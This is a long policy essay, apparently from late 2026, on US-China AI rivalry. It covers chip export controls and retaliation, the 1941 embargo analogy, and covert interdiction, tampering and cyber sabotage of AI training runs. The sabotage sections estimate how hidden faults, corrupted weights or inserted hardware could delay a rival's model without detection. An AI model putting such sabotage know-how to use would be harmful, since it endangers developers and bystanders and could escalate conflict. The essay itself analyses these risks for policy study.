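China's countermeasures come closer to compellence. In December 2024 the Commerce Department tightened its export controls again through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The same month, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Observers widely took the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and electronics.

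The sharpest exchange began in September 2025, when Washington published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. China responded in October with much broader controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and battery technology. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) adds that these controls covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American controls cover foreign-made chips.

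Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan at the end of October 2025, and both governments then suspended their newest measures for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the deal as a direct exchange in which Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its newest rare-earth controls. Belfield had expected sanctions to be mainly an American option, and thought China and others could impose only limited ones. In this case, China's control over mineral supplies was enough to make Washington suspend part of its denial policy. But the main chip controls stayed in force, as did China's April 2025 licensing rules.

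The truce now continues through short extensions. In September 2026 the two sides agreed to extend it to January 10, 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). On November 9 the US Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect with its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China announced a matching extension for rare earths the same day, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

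A week later Washington announced the rule on rented computing. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet on November 24 the ministry extended its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban to January 27, 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the prohibition on exports for American military use remained. Beijing may have valued the truce more than a quick reply to the rule, or it may be saving its strongest measure for the January deadline.

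At the start of December 2026, the truce had about six weeks left. Washington had also announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, and the 90-day period for foreign data centers was due to end on February 17, 2027. For four years, each side has mostly answered economic measures with economic measures. Suspending controls instead of repealing them let both sides de-escalate, but it also lets them restore the controls quickly.

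### The 1941 oil embargo

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, then a French colony. President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on July 26, and the British and Dutch took similar steps. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and could no longer pay for it. Its oil stocks would last perhaps two years. Japan's naval leaders argued that if the country was going to fight, it should do so soon, while it still had fuel and before the American fleet grew much larger. Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China as well as Indochina, which the Japanese army refused to do. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded Southeast Asia, where it planned to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

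Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a total embargo. Irvine Anderson argued in 1975 that the president meant to let some oil through, but that the officials who controlled the frozen funds never released the money, and that by the time Roosevelt learned of this, reversing course would have looked weak. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), saw the policy as more deliberate and connected it with Roosevelt's wish to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had just invaded.

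Historians also disagree about how much the embargo contributed to the war. Japan's leaders had approved the advance southward on July 2, before the freeze, and had accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States, so the embargo may only have determined the timing of a war that was already likely. Some historians give it more weight because it left Japan to choose between abandoning its conquests and running out of fuel.

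Neither account supports the idea that economic pressure is safe because it is mild. The freeze killed nobody, but to Japan's leaders it threatened the navy and the empire. If Anderson is right, it was also harsher than the president who ordered it had intended. The November 2026 chip rule also raises the question of who controls such measures. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it and written the text, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. A rival trying to judge American intentions would have to guess whose view had prevailed.

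### Could denying chips provoke an attack?

The comparison with oil is imperfect. Japan's navy burned its oil, so Japan's position grew worse in absolute terms every day. Chips work for years, so a state that cannot buy new ones can keep training models with those it has. China also makes some of its own chips, whereas Japan had little oil at home. China loses ground relative to the United States, but leaders can usually tolerate that for longer than they can tolerate running out of fuel.

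An intelligence recursion would weaken this reassurance. If a rival with more chips seemed about to begin one, a state merely falling behind might conclude that it had only months left to act. Japan's naval leaders reasoned similarly about the American shipbuilding program.

Conquest is a poorer remedy for China than it was for Japan. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but its factories depend on foreign equipment, materials and expertise, and a war could easily wreck them. China would lose much less from their destruction if it were already cut off from Taiwan's best chips than if it could still buy them, and the damage would fall mostly on its rivals. Total denial would therefore remove one of Beijing's reasons for restraint. Licensed sales of H200s provide such a reason, since they give China a supply that it would lose by attacking.

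Nuclear weapons are another difference from 1941. James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that even a state with a huge advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so China could fall behind without facing conquest. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders who wrongly feared a disarming first strike might still attack to preempt it.

So far the chip controls have not produced a crisis like that of 1941. They have been partial, China has had time to find substitutes, and the two governments have kept bargaining. A complete cutoff during a recursion, with no stated terms for lifting it, would be a much harder test, so the calm since 2022 is weak evidence about how it would end.

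### Coercion compared with negotiation

Belfield's main argument for coercion is that a state can do it alone. An agreement requires the rival's consent, and each side has to trust the other to keep its word. But he expects sanctions to delay a determined state rather than stop it, and to work less well against richer and more powerful targets. When sanctions fail, the state that imposed them faces pressure to escalate.

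Under the agreement Belfield prefers, neither side would deploy an advanced system until it could prove the system was safely aligned, and both would agree in advance on how such a system could be used. Inspectors could check compliance by tracking chips and visiting data centers, and the two states might even install controls that required both to approve certain uses of computing power. Belfield is unsure whether any of this would create enough trust. He thinks a solution might combine threats with talks, as deterrence and arms control arguably supported each other in the Cold War.

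The Busan truce is a modest example of that combination, since both sides made threats and then traded them away. It was much easier to verify than an AI agreement would be. A manufacturer soon notices if its rare earths stop arriving, but the US government has no comparable way to tell whether a Chinese data center has stopped training a model.

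## Interdicting and tampering with AI chips

Export controls openly keep chips from a rival. Once a rival has ordered chips, a state could also seize, delay or alter them before they arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering with chip factories among their examples of covert sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

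Discussions of this rung often conflate four acts. Customs officers may lawfully seize smuggled chips. An intelligence service may secretly divert or delay a shipment, or it may alter hardware so that it breaks down more often. A manufacturer may also build in features that report a chip's location or turn it off, which a government could later use for coercion. A hospital whose scanner fails because of foreign sabotage has a much stronger grievance than a smuggler whose cargo is seized.

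### From design to data center

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips over several months, then packages each processor with stacks of fast memory that come mostly from South Korea. Dell, Super Micro, Quanta and others build the packaged chips into servers. Distributors ship the servers to the data center, where engineers install and test them. The entries in the following table are inferences from how the industry works.

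| Stage | What a hostile state could affect | Who would probably notice first | Could it single out one project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Reliability of every copy, or the launch date of a new chip | The designer's own engineers | No, all buyers get the same design |
| Fabrication | Number of usable chips, delivery dates | The factory, which measures its output constantly | Hardly |
| Memory and packaging | Supply of finished processors, early failures | Factory testers, or buyers months later | Hardly |
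| Server assembly | Reliability of one customer's order | The assembler, or the buyer on inspection | Yes, if the attacker knows who the customer is |
| Shipping | Arrival dates, losses, trust in what arrives | The freight company and the buyer | Yes, unless middlemen hide the destination |
| Installation | Failures in the first weeks of use | The data center's engineers | Yes, but somebody needs access to the site |

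An attacker can target chips more precisely when they are closer to their user, but can reach fewer of them. An accident at TSMC in January 2019 illustrates the drawbacks of sabotage at the factory. The company noticed that one plant was producing too many bad wafers and traced the fault to a contaminated batch of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. It scrapped the wafers and expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter. A saboteur who caused the same damage would have hurt many customers at once and prompted the factory to look for the cause.

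The United States has more opportunities than China to interdict or tamper with AI chips, because American companies design the chips that Chinese developers most want and friendly countries make them. China is stronger as a supplier of the parts around the chip. Zhongji Innolight, for example, is a leading supplier of the optical components that connect chips in American data centers.

### Seizing smuggled chips

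Smuggling gives American officials a lawful reason to intercept AI hardware. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains that a shell company typically imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China within three months. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites Senator Mike Rounds's office, which says reports have identified at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each.

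Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 over chip shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars.

Investigators have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they suspected would go to China. *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), a Reuters report published by Maritime Professional, relies on two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said it was limited to selected shipments under investigation. People in the supply chain described a 2024 case with large trackers on the boxes of Dell servers and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. American agents have used such trackers for decades, including on a crate of export-controlled equipment in 1985.

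None of this has caused a crisis. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the trackers. But agents who can hide a tracker inside a server could hide something else there, and the buyer has only their word that they did not. Smugglers already search for trackers. Prosecutors quoted a message in which one smuggler told another to look carefully for one, adding, "Who knows what they will do."

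### Secret delays and hidden defects

A state that wanted to delay a rival's chips secretly could have a shipment misrouted or held in port. The buyer would see only a late delivery, which is common when chips are in high demand. This is the easiest form of interference to undo, since the attacker can let the shipment arrive. But delaying one shipment by a few weeks would do little to slow a developer that already has tens of thousands of chips running.

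Hidden defects could do more, and there are precedents outside AI. In 2006 about 50 centrifuges were wrecked at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The head of Iran's atomic agency later blamed tampered power supplies imported through Turkey. Documents from Edward Snowden, published in 2014, described how the NSA intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, added surveillance devices and sent it on. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state altering AI chips to delay a rival's project.

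Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models shows how much cover ordinary hardware faults would give a saboteur. Over 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Even so, Meta kept the system doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time.

Those figures suggest that a saboteur could not slow a training run much without being noticed. If each stop delayed a 90-day run by ten minutes, doubling the number of stops would add about six days. Ten times as many stops would more than double the length of the run, but there would be a failure every 18 minutes. The engineers would compare the new servers with older ones, soon suspect the new ones, and could then test or replace them.

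Natanz was also a much easier target than an AI company. Few organizations buy equipment for thousands of centrifuges, so a saboteur could be fairly sure where the power supplies would go. By contrast, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the products that contain its processors. Not all of these products use the large chips that train AI models, but hospitals and banks rent computing power from data centers that have them.

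### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia could track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control.

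The summons was a mild step. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. But within two weeks China was urging companies to avoid the H20, according to headlines collected in the Hoover Institution's *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban*.

The accusation is weak evidence that the H20 had a hidden switch, since it rested on experts whom the regulator did not name. Beijing also had a commercial motive. Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks before the summons, and Chinese chipmakers would benefit if customers stayed away. But a Chinese buyer could not easily prove that Nvidia was telling the truth, and members of Congress were asking for features that would make American chips easier to control.

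### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Those members had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Transformer describes one way to check a chip's location without a satellite signal. A trusted server at a known place contacts the chip and measures how long it takes to send back a reply that proves its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not to identify the building it is in.

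The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on what it would require. Asianet Newsable, relaying a statement from the House committee on China, reports that it would require location checks. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* describes a lighter version that would not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and would accept some of their existing security practices instead.

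The bill gained momentum in November after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American intelligence officials believed the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, The Korea Times, 2026).

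Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that a bill in Congress would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. On December 3, 2026, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defense act. Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

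On November 30, Nvidia said that foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software sends data from the servers to Nvidia but does not control the chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement.

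In its earlier statement against kill switches, Nvidia defended optional software that customers control. Foreign neoclouds will know about Fleet Intelligence but will no longer be able to refuse it. Their governments may also wonder who else could obtain a list of the chips' locations, which would help an intelligence service estimate a country's computing power.

### Who holds the off-switch

A location check becomes much more threatening if the chip also has an off-switch. A government could then turn off a rival's chips, or threaten to, without waiting for the next shipment. If each chip can prove its identity, the government could in principle turn off only those used in one project. But it would have to know who was using which chips, and smugglers and cloud companies make that hard to find out.

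Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The company has an interest in selling chips abroad, but its argument also applies to a government that cares only about security. Hospitals in allied countries would have the same switch in their hardware, and a foreign hacker who learned to use it could turn off American data centers.

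Such a switch has some precedent in chipmaking. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could disable those machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. That switch would keep an invader from using the factories, while an American switch in Chinese data centers would let Washington threaten Beijing in peacetime. Beijing would then have good reason to remove the chips before a crisis.

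Hendrycks and colleagues mention an alternative, "joint off-switches", which would let states disable AI projects together. A country might accept a switch that it helped design and that also bound its rival. If it discovered that its rival had secretly installed one, it would probably see this as evidence of a planned attack.

### The pager attacks in Lebanon

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and parts of Syria, and handheld radios exploded the next day. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had given the devices to its members. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded around 3,000. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation.

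The pagers carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo, which said that a Hungarian firm had made them under license. Former Israeli agents told CBS's *60 Minutes* that Israel had used shell companies to hide its role, and that Hezbollah had bought the radios about ten years before they exploded. The operation shows that a state can infiltrate a careful enemy's supply chain for years and then use ordinary equipment to kill.

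The exploding-device attack on Hezbollah is less useful as a model for slowing an AI project. Hezbollah ordered the devices for its own people, so Israel knew roughly who would carry them, although bystanders were also hurt. Israel and Hezbollah had already been fighting for almost a year. The explosions opened a larger offensive in which Israel began a major bombing campaign within a week and invaded southern Lebanon two weeks after the first blasts.

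Still, a government that found unexplained parts in its AI servers after 2024 could not assume they were meant only to spy or cause faults. It might evacuate the data center and check the electronics in its ministries and armed forces, even if the attacker had only wanted to slow a training run.

### How much delay a state could buy

Interfering with shipments doesn't affect the chips a developer already has. If a country's computing power doubles every year, stopping a tenth of its new chips for a year would leave it about four weeks behind schedule. Stopping all of them would set it back a full year, but an operation on that scale could not stay secret. The country could also make up some of the loss by moving chips from other users to its leading project.

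An attacker would therefore have to start long before the danger was clear. If it waited for signs of an intelligence recursion, the rival would already have installed the chips it needed. If it started a year or two earlier, it would have less evidence that the project was dangerous, and it might ruin chips meant for an ordinary cloud company.

The United States is also losing opportunities to tamper with chips bound for China. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200 and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. Smuggled chips still arrive, but American agents would struggle to tell which laboratory would receive them.

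### What discovery would cost the attacker

A victim that found one altered server would have to wonder whether every other machine from the same country had been altered too. The NSA's interception of network equipment caused this kind of distrust. Cisco, whose boxes appeared in the leaked photographs, complained to President Obama that such operations undermined confidence in American technology. Reuters reported in 2015 that China's central government had removed all of Cisco's products from its approved purchasing list, which had included 60 in 2012. China wanted to favor its own suppliers anyway, so the leaks were probably only part of the reason.

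Even unproven reports of tampering can do damage. In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on Super Micro's circuit boards. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, but Super Micro's shares fell about 40 percent in a day. The Hoover Institution's collection of headlines includes a 2025 report that Xiluodu, one of China's largest dams, had stopped using Western industrial chips because of security concerns.

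A country that stops trusting foreign hardware will put more money into its own. Its chips may be slower and more expensive for years, which would set back its AI projects. But once it has its own designers, factories and suppliers, the attacker can no longer reach its hardware through foreign trade, and the country has less to lose from a break with the attacker. By secretly tampering with chips, the attacker therefore gives up influence that ordinary trade would have preserved, possibly for a delay of only weeks.

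Distrust can also start a dispute when nobody has attacked. Large training systems break down every few hours, so a government that expects sabotage will have plenty of faults to blame on its rival. Ruling out sabotage would require help from the foreign manufacturer, which the government no longer trusts.

### Taiwan's chip plants

An attacker who wanted to stop the production of new AI chips altogether would have to target TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Those plants also supply makers of phones, cars and medical equipment, so a long shutdown would harm countries that have no part in the AI race. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its yearly output, with the loss of chips accounting for a large part of the total.

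Minor damage would probably not halt chip production for long. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said it had more than 70 percent of its tools working again within ten hours. This casts some doubt on Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the supply chain is fragile, at least for brief disruptions. To stop production for months or years, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that only a few companies can replace, or cut Taiwan off from its suppliers.

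Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. If China damaged Taiwan's chip plants to slow American AI, the Taiwanese government would very likely take it for the start of an invasion, and a blockade would look the same. China has had less to lose from damaging the plants since Nvidia stopped selling it H200s, which TSMC makes.

The United States would face a different problem, because it would be attacking a partner. In a 2021 article, *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that Beijing would gain less from conquest. When an American congressman raised a similar idea in 2023, Taiwan's defense minister said his forces would not tolerate it.

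Even anonymous sabotage would be dangerous. Taiwan would suspect China first, whoever was responsible, and would probably put its forces on alert. American and Japanese commanders would then have to decide whether to move ships and aircraft closer. If China was responsible and wanted only to delay an AI project, it would be trying to convince them of that while its own forces were responding to their movements.

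## Cyberattacks, from hidden degradation to open disruption

A state that has failed to keep chips from a rival can still attack the AI project that uses them. Cyberattacks occupy two rungs of the MAIM ladder. Attacks on the lower rung degrade or delay the developer's model without the developer knowing why. Those on the upper rung delete its code or shut down its data center, which makes the sabotage obvious. Both kinds usually require the attacker to gain access to the developer's network well in advance.

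### What the attacks do to a project

Hidden attacks delay a developer's training or make its model worse. If its machines fail more often, training takes longer, but the model should turn out just as well. If somebody has corrupted the training data or the weights, the run may finish on schedule and produce a disappointing model. That is potentially a much bigger loss, because months of computing have produced weights the developer cannot use. The developer may also abandon a sound design because the sabotaged model did badly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some of this damage to come from insiders, including employees whom a foreign state has extorted.

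The harm is limited by *checkpoints*, snapshots that developers save regularly during training and can resume the run from. If a developer notices corruption after a day, it loses about a day of training. If it notices after six weeks, it has to find a checkpoint from before the corruption began, and it may not know when that was.

Saved copies also limit the damage from open disruption. Deleting code does serious harm only if the developer has no copies beyond the intruder's reach. If the cooling fails, chips have to slow down or switch off before they overheat, and training stops until the cooling works again. A power cut also stops training and can black out the neighbors, but neither failure destroys the weights already in storage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that cyberattacks alone would completely prevent AI development, partly because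 developers could move training elsewhere.

### How much time extra failures buy

The crudest hidden attack makes hardware fail more often. Its effect is fairly easy to estimate, because engineers have long studied how ordinary breakdowns slow large computers. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (Cappello, Casanova and Robert, 2009) gives the standard calculation.

Suppose that saving a checkpoint takes C minutes, that a failure occurs every M minutes on average, and that the developer saves a checkpoint every T minutes. Saving then uses up C/T of the time. Each failure wipes out the work done since the last checkpoint, which averages T/2 minutes, so failures use up another T/(2M). Together:

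share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M)

Saving a training run's progress more often increases the time spent saving but reduces the time lost to failures. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when the interval between saves is T = √(2CM), where C is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. The share of time lost is then √(2C/M).

Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, so M, the average time between failures, was about 186 minutes. If saving a checkpoint took half a minute, Meta would have done best to save every 14 minutes, losing about 7 percent of its time. If a saboteur made failures four times as frequent, M would fall to 46 minutes. By saving every 7 minutes instead, Meta could limit the loss to about 15 percent. The run would then take almost 59 days, so the saboteur would have caused more than 1,200 extra failures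 to delay it by about five days.

The example leaves out several things. It assumes that failures strike at random, that the checkpoints themselves are safe, and that the engineers never find the cause. It also treats restarting as instant. Cappello and colleagues correct for this by adding the restart time divided by M, which makes a considerable difference:

| Time to restart after each failure | Time lost normally | Time lost with four times as many failures | Delay to the 54-day run |
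|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 15% | About 5 days |
| 3 minutes | 9% | 21% | About 8 days |
| 10 minutes | 13% | 36% | About 20 days |

Meta's useful time of over 90 percent best fits the middle row. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant work from engineers.

Some developers would lose more training time to an attack than others. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that checkpoints are typically 30 minutes apart, which is too long for a system under attack, and that a widely used communications library waits ten minutes by default before timing out when a machine stops responding. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every training step and slows the run by less than 0.9 percent. Over three months on 9,600 chips, up to 97 percent of the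 system's time went to useful training.

Larger runs are more fragile. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, found in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a run on about 100,000 chips would suffer a failure every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover from each. Only 44 percent of the time would be left for training. A saboteur who doubled the failure rate would leave no time for training. The paper's remedy, which raised useful time to 80 percent, would also limit the damage from such sabotage. It divides the chips into groups so that the rest can keep training while one restarts. If twice as many failures doubled the remaining lost time, the run would take about a third longer.

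Crude interference therefore causes a delay of days, or perhaps a few weeks for the largest runs, far short of the six months Delaney requires of an effective campaign.

### Errors that nobody notices

A subtler attacker would leave the machines running and make them produce wrong results. Chips occasionally make arithmetic errors on their own without any sign of a fault, a problem engineers call *silent data corruption*. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training, and Meta blamed it for six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training.

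These natural errors give a saboteur some cover, but engineers do trace them. On a run with about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, though each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault had affected 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion. Meta now has a tool that repeats a computation and compares the results. However, these are only the errors that the engineers caught, and none came from someone trying to avoid detection.

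There is a precedent for a state deliberately corrupting calculations. In April 2026 researchers at the security firm SentinelOne described fast16, malware from 2005 that tampered with software for high-precision calculations. The Hacker News (2026) quotes them as saying that it could spread through a facility so that all the computers there would produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations". An engineer who checked a suspicious result on another machine there would get the same wrong answer. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Fast16 Malware* (2026) that it was used against Iran and was probably American, and he quotes a description of it as the subtlest sabotage yet found in real malware. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports only that the United States may have developed it. Analysts can work out from the code what the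 malware was meant to do, but not how long it delayed anyone.

The best-known accusation of sabotage against an AI training project was made by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, against one of its interns. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had fired him because he had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with model training, Fortune (2024) reported. It then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance claims that he tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, and that its official projects were unaffected. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company also rejected rumors that the damage had involved thousands of chips and millions of dollars. The intern denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern, according to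 Marketing-Interactive.

If ByteDance is right, one junior employee disrupted a team's training for two months. A foreign intelligence service with a recruit in the right job could presumably do more. The case also suggests how difficult attribution could be between states, because the accused man disputed ByteDance's account even though the company controlled the computers and could question everybody involved. But this is only one case, and neither it nor any other public evidence shows how much a hidden attack could worsen a frontier model.

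### Stuxnet

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as the precedent for covert sabotage. It varied the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it.

Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded from inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010, and thought Stuxnet was a likely reason. Some of the centrifuges would have broken anyway, because they were unreliable. President Ahmadinejad admitted only that malware had caused problems in a limited number of them.

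Estimates of the delay differ even more. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials, whose government had reportedly carried out the attack, put it at 18 months to two years. Sanger noted that other experts were more skeptical. In a 2013 RUSI Journal article, Ivanka Barzashka pointed out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the period of the attacks. She argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses.

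If the higher estimates are right, much of the delay may have come from the confusion the operation caused. Sanger's sources said that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians would shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and that they fired people. They distrusted their instruments so much that they posted staff in the plant to report what they saw by radio. An AI developer that suspected sabotage might similarly shut down a working cluster to search it, and lose more time to the search than to the attack.

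The damage at Natanz was harder to undo than damage to a training run might be. Iran had to replace its broken centrifuges and had trouble importing materials to build new ones, whereas a developer with a clean checkpoint can restore a damaged model in minutes. But Iran could inspect a new centrifuge and be fairly confident that it worked, while a developer can't be nearly as sure that a model is free of hidden faults.

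The Stuxnet operation was also hard to repeat. According to a 2015 Reuters report, the United States tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear program but failed because it could not reach the machines that controlled the program.

A small security company in Belarus discovered the worm in June 2010. It had spread to about 100,000 computers worldwide, though it did little harm to those that did not control centrifuges like Iran's. Iran responded by expanding its own hacking forces, not with military force. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco. A leaked NSA document described that year's attacks on American banks as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear program. Iran kept enriching uranium and later accepted limits on enrichment in negotiations.

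This is a mixed precedent for MAIM. A state secretly damaged a rival's most sensitive project in peacetime, and no war followed. But Iran did not give up the project, and it was much weaker than its attackers. Leaders in Washington or Beijing might not show the same restraint.

### Ukraine's power cuts and NotPetya

Russia's attacks on Ukraine are better precedents for the open rung. On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies. Some operators watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves as the hackers switched off substations, so nobody could blame a software bug. Crews drove out to the substations and restored the power by hand within about six hours.

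A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Analysts at the security firm Dragos later argued that the hackers had meant to cause lasting damage but failed. They had apparently tried to disable equipment that protects the grid, so that the grid would be damaged when engineers turned the power back on.

Months of preparation produced two outages that lasted hours. A data center that lost power for six hours would lose six hours of training, plus the work since its last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. Many data centers also have batteries and generators. To stop a project for months through its power supply, hackers would have to destroy equipment that is slow to replace, and the one apparent attempt in Ukraine failed.

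NotPetya did far more damage, much of it to bystanders. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It spread automatically between computers and reached companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. It even infected the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers over about ten days.

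The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. They responded with sanctions, and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020. The attack hit many countries at once, including members of NATO, but it did not lead to a military response.

Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread beyond their targets, but Stuxnet's developers had tailored it to Natanz, which limited the harm elsewhere. An attacker without time to study an AI company's systems might use something closer to NotPetya. Data centers across the world run much of the same software, so code that wiped the company's servers might also wipe a hospital's. Governments outside the AI dispute would then have a grievance against the attacker, and the conflict would have escalated horizontally by accident.

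### When hidden damage becomes an open attack

The threshold between the two rungs depends on what the victim knows, so the same damage can fall on either side of it. A cooling failure is open sabotage if the operators find an intruder's code in the control system, and an accident if they find a worn-out pump. Corrupting a model's weights is covert sabotage until an engineer works out who did it.

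An attacker doesn't fully control its position on the ladder, because third parties can expose a covert attack. A private company in a third country found Stuxnet, and others analyzed it in public. Neither the United States nor Iran chose when the world learned about it, and the publicity made it harder for both governments to pretend that nothing had happened. A security firm that found sabotage at an AI company would also have strong reasons to publish, and might do so in the middle of a crisis.

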